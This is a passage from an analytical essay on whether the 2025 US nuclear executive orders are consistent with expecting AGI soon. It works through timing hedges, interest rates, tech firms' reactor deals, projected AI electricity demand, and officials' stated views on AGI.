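This is positive only if *p* is below one third. Someone who thinks AGI will probably come before the plant should therefore not commit, even though the plant would be a good investment if AGI came later.

Now suppose that the official can spend 0.05 on a permit and put off the decision to build until the date of AGI is clear. If AGI comes first, the official loses only the 0.05. If it comes later, the official builds the plant and gains 0.5 from it. The average gain is

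0.5(1 − *p*) − 0.05,

which is positive for any *p* below nine tenths.

| Chance that AGI comes first | Average gain from committing now | Average gain from buying the permit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 30 percent | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 50 percent | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| 70 percent | −0.55 | 0.10 |
| 90 percent | −0.85 | 0 |

With these numbers, the permit is the better choice whenever the chance of AGI coming first (*p*) is above 5 percent. This slightly understates the case for early construction because it ignores the effect of delaying the plant. If the delay cut the plant's value from 1.5 to 1.3, buying the permit would still be profitable for any *p* below about 0.83, but committing at once would be better for any *p* below about 0.21.

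The example also overstates the value of waiting by letting the official learn the date of AGI before building. In reality, if AGI had not come by the time the permit arrived, the official would still have to guess whether it would come during construction. Suppose *p* is 0.6, made up of a 0.4 probability that AGI comes before the permit arrives and a 0.2 probability that it comes during construction. An official who receives the permit before AGI has come then faces a one-in-three chance that it will come before the plant opens. At those odds building only breaks even, so the official has spent 0.05 on a permit that is worth nothing.

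Suppose instead that the probability of AGI arriving is 0.55 before the permit is granted and only 0.05 during construction. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time the permit is granted, the chance that it arrives during construction is one in nine. On average, building then gains a third of a unit, and the permit is worth 0.10 after its cost. A staged hedge therefore suits people who think AGI will come either very soon or much later. It is less useful to people who expect AGI sometime in the 2030s, because they would learn little by waiting a few years.

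Among the measures in the four orders, this reasoning favours licensing reform over committed construction. Faster NRC decisions make permits for later plants cheaper, and nobody has to build those plants if AGI arrives first. Test reactors can also be part of a staged hedge, since they show which designs work before anyone pays for a fleet. Private developers can stage their spending too. Dow and X-energy, for example, have left the final decision to build the Long Mott project in Texas until after the permit. However, if Guerra and Khlaaf are right that haste will weaken radiation protection, faster licensing will also raise the risk of accidents.

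For someone with short timelines, the goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 is much harder to defend as a hedge. An official who set *p* at 0.6 or 0.7 would expect to lose 0.4 to 0.55 of each plant's cost, using the invented numbers. The order only tells the DOE to work with industry towards this goal, but Pendleton and Schuessler report that the government has since announced an $80 billion partnership with the reactor builder Westinghouse to deploy a fleet of reactors, in return for a share of the profits and a possible 20 percent stake. Someone who defended spending on that scale purely as a hedge would have to think that AGI is fairly unlikely to come before the reactors, or that the reactors would keep much of their value afterwards.

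### The objection from interest rates

A nuclear plant's owners pay most of its cost before it opens and earn the money back over decades, so the plant's value depends heavily on interest rates. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be higher if people expected transformative AI soon. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill everyone, because they don't expect to be alive to spend the money. Borrowers must then offer a higher return to persuade people to lend.

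A standard formula for the real interest rate *r* captures both effects:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*.

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of human extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. It rises to 8 percent if expected growth rises to 7 percent, or if growth stays the same and people come to believe there is a 5 percent chance of extinction each year.

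An increase of this size would greatly reduce the value of a new reactor's earnings. Suppose a plant takes ten years to build and then earns the same amount every year for 60 years. Its earnings are worth about 20.6 years' income today at a 3 percent rate, but only about 5.7 years' income at 8 percent, a fall of 72 percent. For a project that takes two years to build and runs for 15, the fall would be only 35 percent. An official who expects AGI soon, and expects rates to rise because of it, therefore has a reason to prefer quick projects with short lives, even before considering demand for the power.

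One reply is that the objection partly counts the same problem twice. The worked example already gives the plant no value if AGI comes first, which is largely the same case in which growth or danger pushes discount rates up. If AGI comes late, the economy may grow normally for much of the time before it arrives, and the plant's earnings in those years should be discounted at an ordinary rate rather than at 8 percent.

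This reply seems correct, but it exposes a weakness in the hedge. If the plant becomes worthless once AGI arrives, AGI must come long after the plant opens for the owners to recover their money. Consider again the plant that takes ten years to build and runs for 60. If its lifetime earnings are worth 1.5 times its cost at a 3 percent discount rate, it would have to run for about 27 years to cover that cost. A plant begun in 2026 and opened in 2036 would break even in about 2063, so even AGI in 2050, the experts' median, would come too early. The hedge can justify committed construction only if AGI is very late or if the plant keeps a good part of its value after AGI, for instance because homes and factories still buy its power.

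Another reply is that interest rates reflect what lenders expect, and officials may expect something different. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used their argument mainly to infer lenders' expectations, and concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades. If officials expect AGI and lenders do not, the government can lock in a low rate for 30 years. That helps to pay for a reactor, but it doesn't show that a reactor is the best use of the money. Officials who were confident that rates would jump could instead borrow now and lend the money later at the higher rate.

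Interest rates might also not rise. People who fear that AGI will make human labour nearly worthless have a reason to save more beforehand, so that they own something that still earns an income, and enough of them doing so would push rates down. And if AGI made electricity scarce, a plant's income could rise along with the interest rate, whereas the calculation above keeps that income fixed.

The objection is much weaker against a permit than against a plant, because a permit costs little and its owner can look at interest rates again before deciding whether to build.

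### What the technology companies have bought

If reactors are a sensible hedge against late AGI, the companies that spend the most on AI should want some of that hedge too. According to Pendleton and Schuessler, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had signed nuclear deals for up to about 13 GW by March 2026. About half of this comes from power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity at a fixed price, and the rest from direct partnerships with companies developing new reactors.

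The figures below divide the total by type of plant. They are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than 13 GW.

| Type of supply | Deals | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors already running | Amazon at Susquehanna (1.9 GW); Meta at Clinton (1.1 GW) and at plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania (2.2 GW) | 5.2 GW |
| Restarts and uprates | Microsoft at Three Mile Island Unit 1 (0.8 GW); Meta in Ohio and Pennsylvania (0.4 GW) | 1.3 GW |
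| New reactors | Alphabet with Kairos Power (0.5 GW) and Elementl (1.8 GW); Amazon with X-energy (0.3 GW); Meta with TerraPower (2.8 GW) and Oklo (1.2 GW) | 6.6 GW |

About 40 percent of the total is therefore power from reactors that were already running when the companies signed. The deals would cover a little over 18 percent of data-centre demand in a mid-range projection for 2035, but only about 11 percent without those reactors. Excluding them entirely would understate the deals' effect, since Clinton was due to close in 2027 and its owner kept it open because of Meta's contract. However, Meta buys only the plant's clean energy credits, which count towards its climate target. The electricity still goes to the regional market rather than to Meta's data centres.

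The deals for new reactors mostly involve modest capital, a site or an advance agreement to buy power. Amazon invested in X-energy through financing rounds that raised $700 million from all investors, about 0.1 percent of what the large technology companies were on course to spend on data centres in 2026. Pendleton and Schuessler conclude that the technology companies' interest has not led to financial backing that would let reactor builders plan a fleet.

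This does look like a hedge, like the permit in the worked example. Alphabet's agreement with the developer Elementl covers three sites of 600 megawatts each and leaves the choice of reactor for later. Meta's deal with TerraPower supports two reactors that could deliver power from 2032, and gives Meta rights to the energy from up to six more by 2035. Both companies have secured a place in the queue while leaving much of the spending for later. In an article for The Capitol Forum, Pendleton himself described the companies' nuclear commitments as a long-range aspiration and, in the meantime, "a hedge".

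Pendleton did not mean a hedge against the date of AGI, though, and companies that had never thought about AGI might well have signed the same contracts for other reasons. He attributes the deals to nuclear power's climate-friendly reputation. The technology companies also have good reasons to keep their stakes small, whatever they expect from AI. They are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which leaves less cash for slow projects. No small modular reactor is operating commercially in the United States, and the last large project, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished seven years late and more than $30 billion over budget. An accident anywhere in the world could also damage the reputation of a company with its name on a reactor.

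The evidence would be stronger if companies that expected AGI sooner bought less nuclear power. Microsoft is the only one of the four without a direct partnership for new reactors, but it said in 2024 that it did not intend to own or operate any power plants, which explains this without reference to AGI. The terms of most of the deals are secret, so it is hard to know how much a company would have to pay to leave one if AGI came early.

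The firm contracts for existing plants may be better evidence of what the companies expect. Microsoft has agreed to buy the whole output of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for 20 years from its planned restart in 2027, and Amazon's contract at Susquehanna runs until 2042. A company that expected AGI by 2027, and thought electricity would matter little afterwards, would have no obvious reason to sign either. These buyers apparently think power will still be valuable in the 2040s, perhaps because they think AGI is far off, or because they expect AI to go on needing electricity after AGI arrives.

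## The reply that AI will need the power after AGI arrives

If electricity keeps its value after AGI arrives, a reactor that opens too late for the race to AGI can still be a good investment. The worked example set *A*, the value of the reactors' power for AI if AGI comes first, at zero, and this reply implies that *A* should be higher. With the same invented numbers and a 70 percent chance that AGI comes first, committing to a plant breaks even when *A* is about 0.79, roughly half of what the power is worth if AGI comes later.

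AI companies would want electricity to run copies of the AGI and to train its successors. Factory owners might want far more, to replace human workers with machines. Companies already use tens of gigawatts to run AI, so there is good evidence that it takes a lot of power. The projected demand from automated industry is by far the largest, but it depends on an economic model.

### Running copies of the AGI

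Epoch AI estimated in *AI energy use* that AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, all of it for systems short of AGI. By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 of the larger sites, which could draw a total of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Data centres like these use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so the 99 sites use about 12 to 16 GW, as much as 14 to 18 large reactors produce.

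Owners of data centres built before AGI arrives would be very unlikely to shut them down once the AI in them became more useful. But these data centres would already have electricity, so a reactor that opens in 2037 needs new demand or has to win customers from plants already running.

New demand could come from running more copies of the AI, but the first few million might need no new power stations. Under Amodei's definition, the resources used to train powerful AI can also run millions of copies of it. Anthropic expected training a leading model to take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, so two million copies on the same chips would use 2.5 kilowatts each. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2,200 a year per copy. Someone working full time at $30 an hour earns about $60,000 a year. A company whose copies could do that person's job would want to run many more of them,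 and could afford to pay several times the usual price for power. Each extra copy would be worth less as copies became common, but its value could fall a lot and still exceed the cost of its electricity.

More efficient chips would reduce this demand. Epoch AI found that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. If that continued for ten years, and the owner kept replacing the chips, the same two million copies would need about 0.17 GW in 2037 instead of 5 GW. A single large reactor could then run nearly six times as many copies. AI will therefore use more electricity in total only if companies increase their computing by more than 40 percent a year. So far they have increased it much faster.

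Forecasters expect demand to keep growing until at least 2030. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, and Epoch AI forecast that US power demand from AI could rise from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030 (Huq, 2025). EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) estimates that data centres of all kinds use 4 to 5 percent of US electricity now and could use 9 to 17 percent by 2030, depending on how many planned projects companies finish.

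*How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the research institute RAND, gives much larger numbers for the whole world: 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. Going from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to 327 GW at the end of 2030 would require growth of about 61 percent a year. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes the 327 GW as an upper figure that assumes continued exponential growth in chip supply. EPRI's newer estimate is probably the better guide for the United States because it starts from actual construction projects.

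None of these forecasts depends on AGI. They are good evidence that AI will use a lot of power in 2030 if progress continues as it has, but only indirect evidence about what happens after AGI.

### Training its successors

In EPRI's white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest single training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, up from somewhat more than 100 MW in mid-2025. They attribute the increase mainly to growth in training compute, by a factor of four to five a year. Power has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.2 a year, partly because chips have become more efficient.

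It is hard to know whether this growth would continue after AGI arrives. An AGI might find ways to train its successors with much less computing. Its owner could then use less electricity, or use just as much to train a better model. Companies have so far used more efficient chips to train larger models, which suggests that they would choose the better model. But each of those larger models brought them closer to AGI, and they might be more cautious about going beyond it.

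Training is also the demand that a deliberate slowdown would cut first, since companies could presumably go on running the systems they had.

### Automating physical industry

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and calculates how fast an economy could grow without human workers. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

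Doubling the number of factories today would achieve little, because there would be nobody to staff the new ones. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, their owners could put nearly all of the output into more factories. Binder finds that output would then double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If owners reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months.

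Electricity would grow more slowly at first, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity output doubles about four years after AGI and again in the next two. US power stations now produce an average of about 500 GW. To match that growth if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, they would need to produce about 1,000 GW by the end of 2031 and 2,000 GW by the end of 2033.

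Binder's calculation depends on a stronger kind of AGI than some forecasts predict for 2027. An AI that automates only programming would not start this process. Binder also writes that current systems are "not close to AGI". An Effective Altruism Forum contributor who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables show what factories need from one another, but not whether voters would allow such growth or how long companies would take to design factories that run without people.

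People also disagree about whether energy would limit the growth. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, a LessWrong essay about the same possibility, objected that its doubling times for self-copying factories were too short if the factories ran on solar panels, because the energy needed sets a minimum time for each doubling. If the reader is right, electricity would be even more valuable during the boom, since it would be one of the limits on growth.

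But the four orders would contribute proportionally less to a larger boom. Ten large reactors would produce an average of about 9 GW, less than 2 percent of the 500 GW that Binder's economy adds in its first four years. The reactors' power would be valuable, but at that pace the country would add the same amount about every four weeks.

### How large one data centre could become

Demand could become very large even without automated factories. Epoch AI put the largest operational AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. This is its IT power, the capacity available to the chips and other computing equipment, without cooling. The power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. If the largest data centre did the same, its IT power in gigawatts *t* years after September 2026 would be

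0.946 × 2^*t*.

This gives about 15 GW in September 2030 and about 60 GW in September 2032. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, so the 2032 site would need 73 to 91 GW, nearly as much as the US nuclear fleet can produce.

Small changes in the growth rate make a large difference. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the six records set since mid-2024 and found that the record had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The three record sites due in 2028 come to about half of what this trend predicts. When Epoch AI allowed a different growth rate for future sites, it found a factor of 1.5 a year.

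| Growth each year | Basis | September 2030 | September 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Epoch AI's fit to planned sites | 5 GW | 11 GW |
| 2 times | Yearly doubling | 15 GW | 60 GW |
| 2.3 times | Epoch AI's fit to past records | 26 GW | 140 GW |

The slowest of these growth rates fits the construction plans best. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. Yearly doubling would require about 3 GW by then. The site also appears to be running late, since Epoch AI had expected the fourth building by late 2027 (*Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles*, 2025). But Epoch AI regards the planned sites as weak evidence of a slowdown, because there are only five of them and their dates may change.

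Forecasts have also been too low before. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's projection that training could demand up to 1 GW at a single location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Two data centres had already passed 1 GW by late November 2026, and the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1.25 GW. However, RAND's projection was for training runs, and one run may use only part of a data centre.

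The trend could break for an obvious reason, which is money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The 15 GW site would cost about $540 billion to $680 billion, nearly as much as the large technology companies were on course to spend on all their data centres in 2026. The 60 GW site would cost $2.2 trillion to $2.7 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by five of these companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That could be true of the next few sites but not of one that costs over $2 trillion.

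At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, the 15 GW site would also need the equivalent of 18 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of only 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips' energy efficiency improved by 40 percent a year until 2030, filling the site would take the equivalent of nearly 70 million.

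Efficiency gains could also let computing keep growing without more power. The computing capacity of the record site has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, faster than its power. If computing growth slowed to a factor of 1.4 a year, better chips could provide all of it without extra electricity.

Finally, there may be nowhere to build such a site. Its computing equipment alone would need 60 GW, nearly twice the peak demand of New York State, which Epoch AI puts at around 31 GW. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) looked for places in the United States that could support very large AI data centres by 2030 and found that most candidates had only moderate potential. The best were two sites in Texas and one in Missouri.

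Companies can avoid this problem by using several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread across a dozen data centres, although it expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first. Total demand would be about the same, and a single large reactor would suit an 800 MW site much better than a 60 GW one. Nuclear power would therefore lose little if individual sites stopped growing, but it would lose a lot from a shortage of money or chips, because that would limit total demand.

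### Whether an early start would still help

AGI might speed up design, licensing and construction so much that reactors begun after it arrives would open almost as soon as those begun in 2025. So even very large demand for power after AGI isn't enough to show that anyone should have started building reactors in 2025.

Suppose that a plant begun in mid-2025 would normally take 12 years, and that AGI arrives at the end of 2027. About 21 percent of the work would be done by then. If AGI cuts the whole process to five years, the remaining 79 percent takes about four, and the plant opens at the end of 2031. A plant begun just after AGI arrives opens at the end of 2032, so starting two and a half years earlier brings the opening forward by about one year.

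AGI would probably speed up some stages of a reactor project more than others. It could write a safety analysis in an afternoon, but concrete would still have to cure, and only a few factories can forge a reactor's largest steel parts. Binder expects machine tools to be scarce just after AGI, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Reactor builders would have to compete for crews with companies building robot factories. These constraints look like a good argument for starting reactor projects early.

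That depends on what work is done in the early years. Suppose that design and licensing take five of the 12 years and construction takes seven, and that AGI cuts the first stage to one year but leaves the second unchanged. The plant begun in 2025 is halfway through the first stage when AGI arrives, finishes it six months later, and opens in mid-2035. The plant begun just after AGI arrives opens at the end of 2035. The early start gains only six months, even less than before, because the owners spent the time before AGI on work that AGI then made faster.

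An official would keep much more of the lead by starting with work that will still be slow after AGI arrives. If a forging plant takes as long to build after AGI as before, starting it two and a half years earlier means it opens two and a half years earlier. The same applies to building enrichment plants and to training construction crews, who learn by building reactors.

If the aim is to have power after an early AGI, the measures on fuel and workers in Executive Order 14302 look more useful than licensing reform, which was the most attractive measure as a hedge against late AGI. The goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 also looks better than it did as a hedge, because it would give forging companies orders and crews practice.

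There is still a case for licensing reform, because some delays come from the law. An AGI could prepare an application quickly, but it could not shorten a public hearing or a statutory comment period. If Congress and the NRC did not change the rules, licensing might be one of the slowest stages of a nuclear project after AGI.

### What AI has done for nuclear projects so far

Developers already use AI to prepare licence applications, though there is little evidence of how much time it saves. The best-known effort is a partnership that Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia announced on 24 March 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Microsoft, NVIDIA team up to boost nuclear power with AI*). The software drafts licensing documents, checks for gaps and inconsistencies, and compares applications with earlier permits. Other tools simulate construction, including its schedule and cost, so that builders can find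 clashes before they begin.

Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* claims that Aalo Atomics, a reactor developer, used Microsoft's software to reduce "the time-intensive permitting process by 92%" and save an estimated $80 million a year. Microsoft gives no baseline, and it is unclear whether the 92% refers to staff hours, the time needed to draft an application, or the time until a regulator approves it. Microsoft sells the software, so it has an interest in reporting a large reduction.

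Even if the figure is right, the whole project might not get much shorter. If drafting took two years of a 12-year project, a 92 percent cut would save 22 months, or about 15 percent of the total. The regulator would still have to review the application, and the developer would still have to build the plant.

Microsoft gives no figures for its other users. Idaho National Laboratory uses the software to assemble engineering and safety reports, and Southern Nuclear, which operates reactors, uses AI assistants in its engineering and licensing work. World Nuclear News' *Microsoft, Nvidia team up for AI for nuclear* reported that the start-up Everstar is working with the DOE and two national laboratories, and hopes to "compress the nuclear value chain by an order of magnitude", from licensing to operations.

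Most of this work concerns documents. *Two new partnerships forged in AI and nuclear sectors* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes one exception, a partnership in which the fuel company Centrus plans to use software from Palantir as it expands its capacity to enrich uranium. If AI sped up that expansion, it would shorten one of the stages that might otherwise hold back reactors after AGI. So far, though, the evidence fits the example in which paperwork becomes quick and construction stays slow.

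### If the contest is over before the reactors open

An official might accept that AI will need far more power in the 2030s but still think that new nuclear power will come too late to matter, because the first country to reach AGI will already have a decisive lead.

Binder's numbers give some support to this view. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. A country that fell behind would find it very hard to catch up by opening power stations later. Each plant would also matter less as the economy grew. One gigawatt is about 0.2 percent of average US generation now, but would be about 0.05 percent after generation had doubled twice.

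However, the race might continue for years after AGI. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win a later race for industrial dominance. They divide the industrial explosion into phases, beginning with AI that directs human workers, followed by machines that copy themselves without people. In the first phase, a country with many experienced builders could have an advantage over one with better AI. The United States would then benefit from having forging plants, fuel and trained crews by 2028 or 2030, even if its new reactors were still years from opening.

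People would also still need electricity after someone had won the race to AGI. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and most of that would need power. A reactor that opens in 2035 could therefore be worth building for an official who wants the country to be rich after AGI, but it is much harder to justify if the only goal is to reach AGI first.

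## The reply that the orders never rested on a belief in near AGI

Someone who expects AGI soon might still want reactors, either as a hedge in case AGI comes late or to meet the demand for power after it arrives. An official who doesn't expect AGI soon needs neither reason to want them. Perhaps Trump and his advisers wanted nuclear power for reasons unrelated to the date of AGI, in which case they held no belief in near AGI that the orders could conflict with.

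### The reasons in the four texts

Trump never mentioned AGI in the orders, and he named AI in only six passages, four of them in Executive Order 14299. Executive Order 14301 has one reference to data centres and none to AI.

| Order | Where AI or data centres appear | Other stated reasons and aims |
|---|---|---|
| 14299 | The opening, the rules for DOE sites and the fuel bank | Secure power for military bases, nuclear exports, fuel recycling |
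| 14300 | The opening, once | Independence from rival countries, jobs, a larger share of the world nuclear market |
| 14301 | The opening, once | Reviving American reactor research, energy for manufacturing, transport, farming and defence |
| 14302 | The opening, once | Foreign dominance of reactor designs and fuel, the industrial base, training workers |

Deleting every mention of AI and data centres from the last three orders would not change any instruction to an agency. In Executive Order 14299, it would remove the plan to treat some AI data centres as critical defence facilities and the first stated use for reactors on DOE land. But the order's text in the Federal Register also allows reactors there for "other critical or national security needs", so the energy secretary could approve one that never powers a data centre.

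Some of the provisions promote reactor exports, which would do nothing for American AI. Before a US company can sell a reactor abroad, the government needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer's country, called a 123 Agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Kaufman, in *13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power* (2025), counted 25 of these agreements, covering 49 countries. Trump told the State Department to pursue at least 20 more by the end of the 120th Congress, in January 2029. The US is competing for exports with Russia, which is helping Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey build their first nuclear plants.

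In Executive Order 14300, Trump cited the blackouts in Spain and Portugal as a reason to favor power that operators can call on when they need it ("dispatchable" power) over intermittent power. This argument concerns the whole grid and would apply equally in a country with no AI companies.

The best evidence in the texts that AI did matter is the opening of Executive Order 14302, the White House's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), where Trump listed the race to dominate AI first among three challenges. But he then complained of industrial decline, citing the dominance of foreign reactor designs, the nearly 40 years the United States had taken to add as much nuclear capacity as another developed country added in ten, and heavy US dependence on foreign uranium and enrichment. His remedies included turning surplus plutonium into reactor fuel and expanding nuclear apprenticeships,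 which would take years to produce results under any forecast of AGI.

In the DOE's summary of the orders, Michael Goff of the Office of Nuclear Energy gave AI a similar place. He mentioned it in only one of his nine headings, though he ended by citing the "pressing need for more American energy to meet the challenges of AI". The public case for the orders clearly included AI, but not a date for AGI.

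The goal of a much larger nuclear fleet also predates Trump's second term. According to Kaufman, the Biden administration proposed in November 2024 to build 200 GW of new nuclear capacity by mid-century, two-thirds of the 300 GW that Trump's target requires. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, told Kaufman that most of the NRC order covered work that was already in progress or required by the ADVANCE Act, which Biden signed in 2024. The Semafor opinion column *The US nuclear push requires more urgent execution at scale* (2026) traces federal support to the Obama administration's loan for the Vogtle plant. The columnist's firm has stakes in two reactor companies, so the columnist has reason to stress that this support will last.

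### Officials on AGI and its date

At the signing, officials talked about China, reliable power and regulation. Daly and McDermott's *Trump signs executive orders to speed development of U.S. nuclear power* (2025) quotes Burgum on winning an "AI arms race with China". Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, promised "affordable, reliable, safe and secure power". Energy Secretary Chris Wright posted that geothermal, nuclear and natural gas were the key to the country remaining the world's energy powerhouse. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that the country was not keeping up with its adversaries, Kaufman reported. None of these remarks includes a view on when AGI will arrive.

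Vice President JD Vance has the clearest link to a forecast of AGI by 2027. Two days before the signing, the *New York Times* published an interview in which Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper" by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. The newsletter Faster, Please! identifies the paper as *AI 2027*. Vance said he was worried, and that people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity. The same day, according to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, he called AI an "arms race" and warned that if the United States paused, it might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by China.

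The interview shows that Vance knew of the forecast before Trump signed the orders, but not that he accepted its dates, since he could find the scenario worrying without thinking it likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also name Vance as a reader of *AI 2027*, but they may be relying on the same interview.

David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, was much more sceptical. In a post on 9 August 2025, he declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full. Sacks argued against a "rapid take-off", in which one company's model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that different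 models were becoming good at different things. He added that people still had to set the models' goals and check their work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

Sacks's evidence counts more against one company racing ahead than against AGI by 2027, because several companies could reach AGI within months of each other. He also wrote the post 11 weeks after the signing in May, when he may have been less sceptical. But the post is the clearest statement on AGI by any of these officials, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief at issue in the mismatch argument.

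Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, also dismissed near AGI. In *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025), Mowshowitz complained that Krishnan had so far given no reason except GPT-5, the model OpenAI released that August. Mowshowitz quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who on 31 August still expected that a company could build powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. Mowshowitz thought this much too fast. White House advisers were therefore disagreeing with Anthropic within months of the White House receiving its forecast.

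Kratsios's office received it, but he has been less direct. On 18 October 2025, the newsletter Statecraft interviewed him remotely for a conference. The interviewer said the venue's hosts tend to worry more about AI than Kratsios does, and asked what he would say to them. Kratsios replied that the country was in an AI race and could not control what others built. He said he did not want to wake up in 20 years, when his child was about to go to college, and regret that the United States had not done more to lead. This offhand remark is weak evidence at most that he did not expect AGI in 2027, since someone who did might not picture such an ordinary 2045.

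### An AI race with no finish line

When officials talk about winning an AI race, they do not always mean a race to AGI. At least one senior official, Sacks, wrote about helping America "win the AI race" in the same post in which he called AGI overhyped. Some people in Washington do seem to mean a race to AGI, however. The Economist describes a widespread idea there of a contest with China that ends in "triumph or defeat".

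In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), Kratsios said that people often ask him what winning the race meant in the administration's AI plan, and that he always answers "adoption, adoption, adoption". By this he means that the United States wins if American agencies, companies and consumers use American AI, and if the rest of the world does too.

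On this definition, the contest resembles a struggle for market share, which can go on for decades. Electricity in 2035 would help American companies serve customers then, so it isn't a problem that the reactors open after 2027. Pendleton and Schuessler's complaint would remain, since the companies also need power for the data centres they are building now, but that complaint does not depend on beliefs about AGI.

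Kratsios did give Statecraft one short deadline. He thought the United States had a window of "the next year or two" in which it could be the only powerful supplier of chips, models and applications together, because China could not make enough chips to export. New American reactors would also come too late for that window, and they would have little effect on it anyway, since a foreign data centre that buys American chips runs them on its own country's electricity. His urgency was about trade and is not a sign of short AGI timelines.

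### What changed in 2026

The administration took AI's dangers more seriously in 2026. Kratsios gave the Milken Institute interview in May, soon after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find security flaws. He said that as models improved, the government needed to be able to test them for many kinds of risk, including biological and nuclear ones. The White House had also called for this capacity in the legislative proposal it sent to Congress the month before. Kratsios still gave no date for AGI. Asked whether AI would cause enough layoffs to affect unemployment, he said that he was not a labour economist and was optimistic about American workers.

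Vance's public tone on AI became darker. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that he was uneasy about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person, and contrasted this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years away could have the same moral and religious worries.

The largest change in vocabulary came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The name suggests that the White House no longer regarded superintelligence as too speculative for a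 presidential ceremony, a clear change from Sacks's post a year earlier.

The accord is weaker evidence of when anyone expected AGI. Outside auditors would make sense whether superintelligence were two years away or 20, and a company could agree to them to improve its reputation or avoid stricter laws. The accord also came 16 months after the nuclear orders. Even if every official who supported it expected AGI within a year, we would not know what they had expected in May 2025.

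The accord is far weaker than what the *AI 2027* team now recommends. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement by AI systems, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. A government that seriously planned for this could expect reactors to open years before superintelligence. Because the date depends partly on political choices, an official who thought AGI was technically possible by 2027 might still not have expected it by then.

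### Inferring belief from the orders

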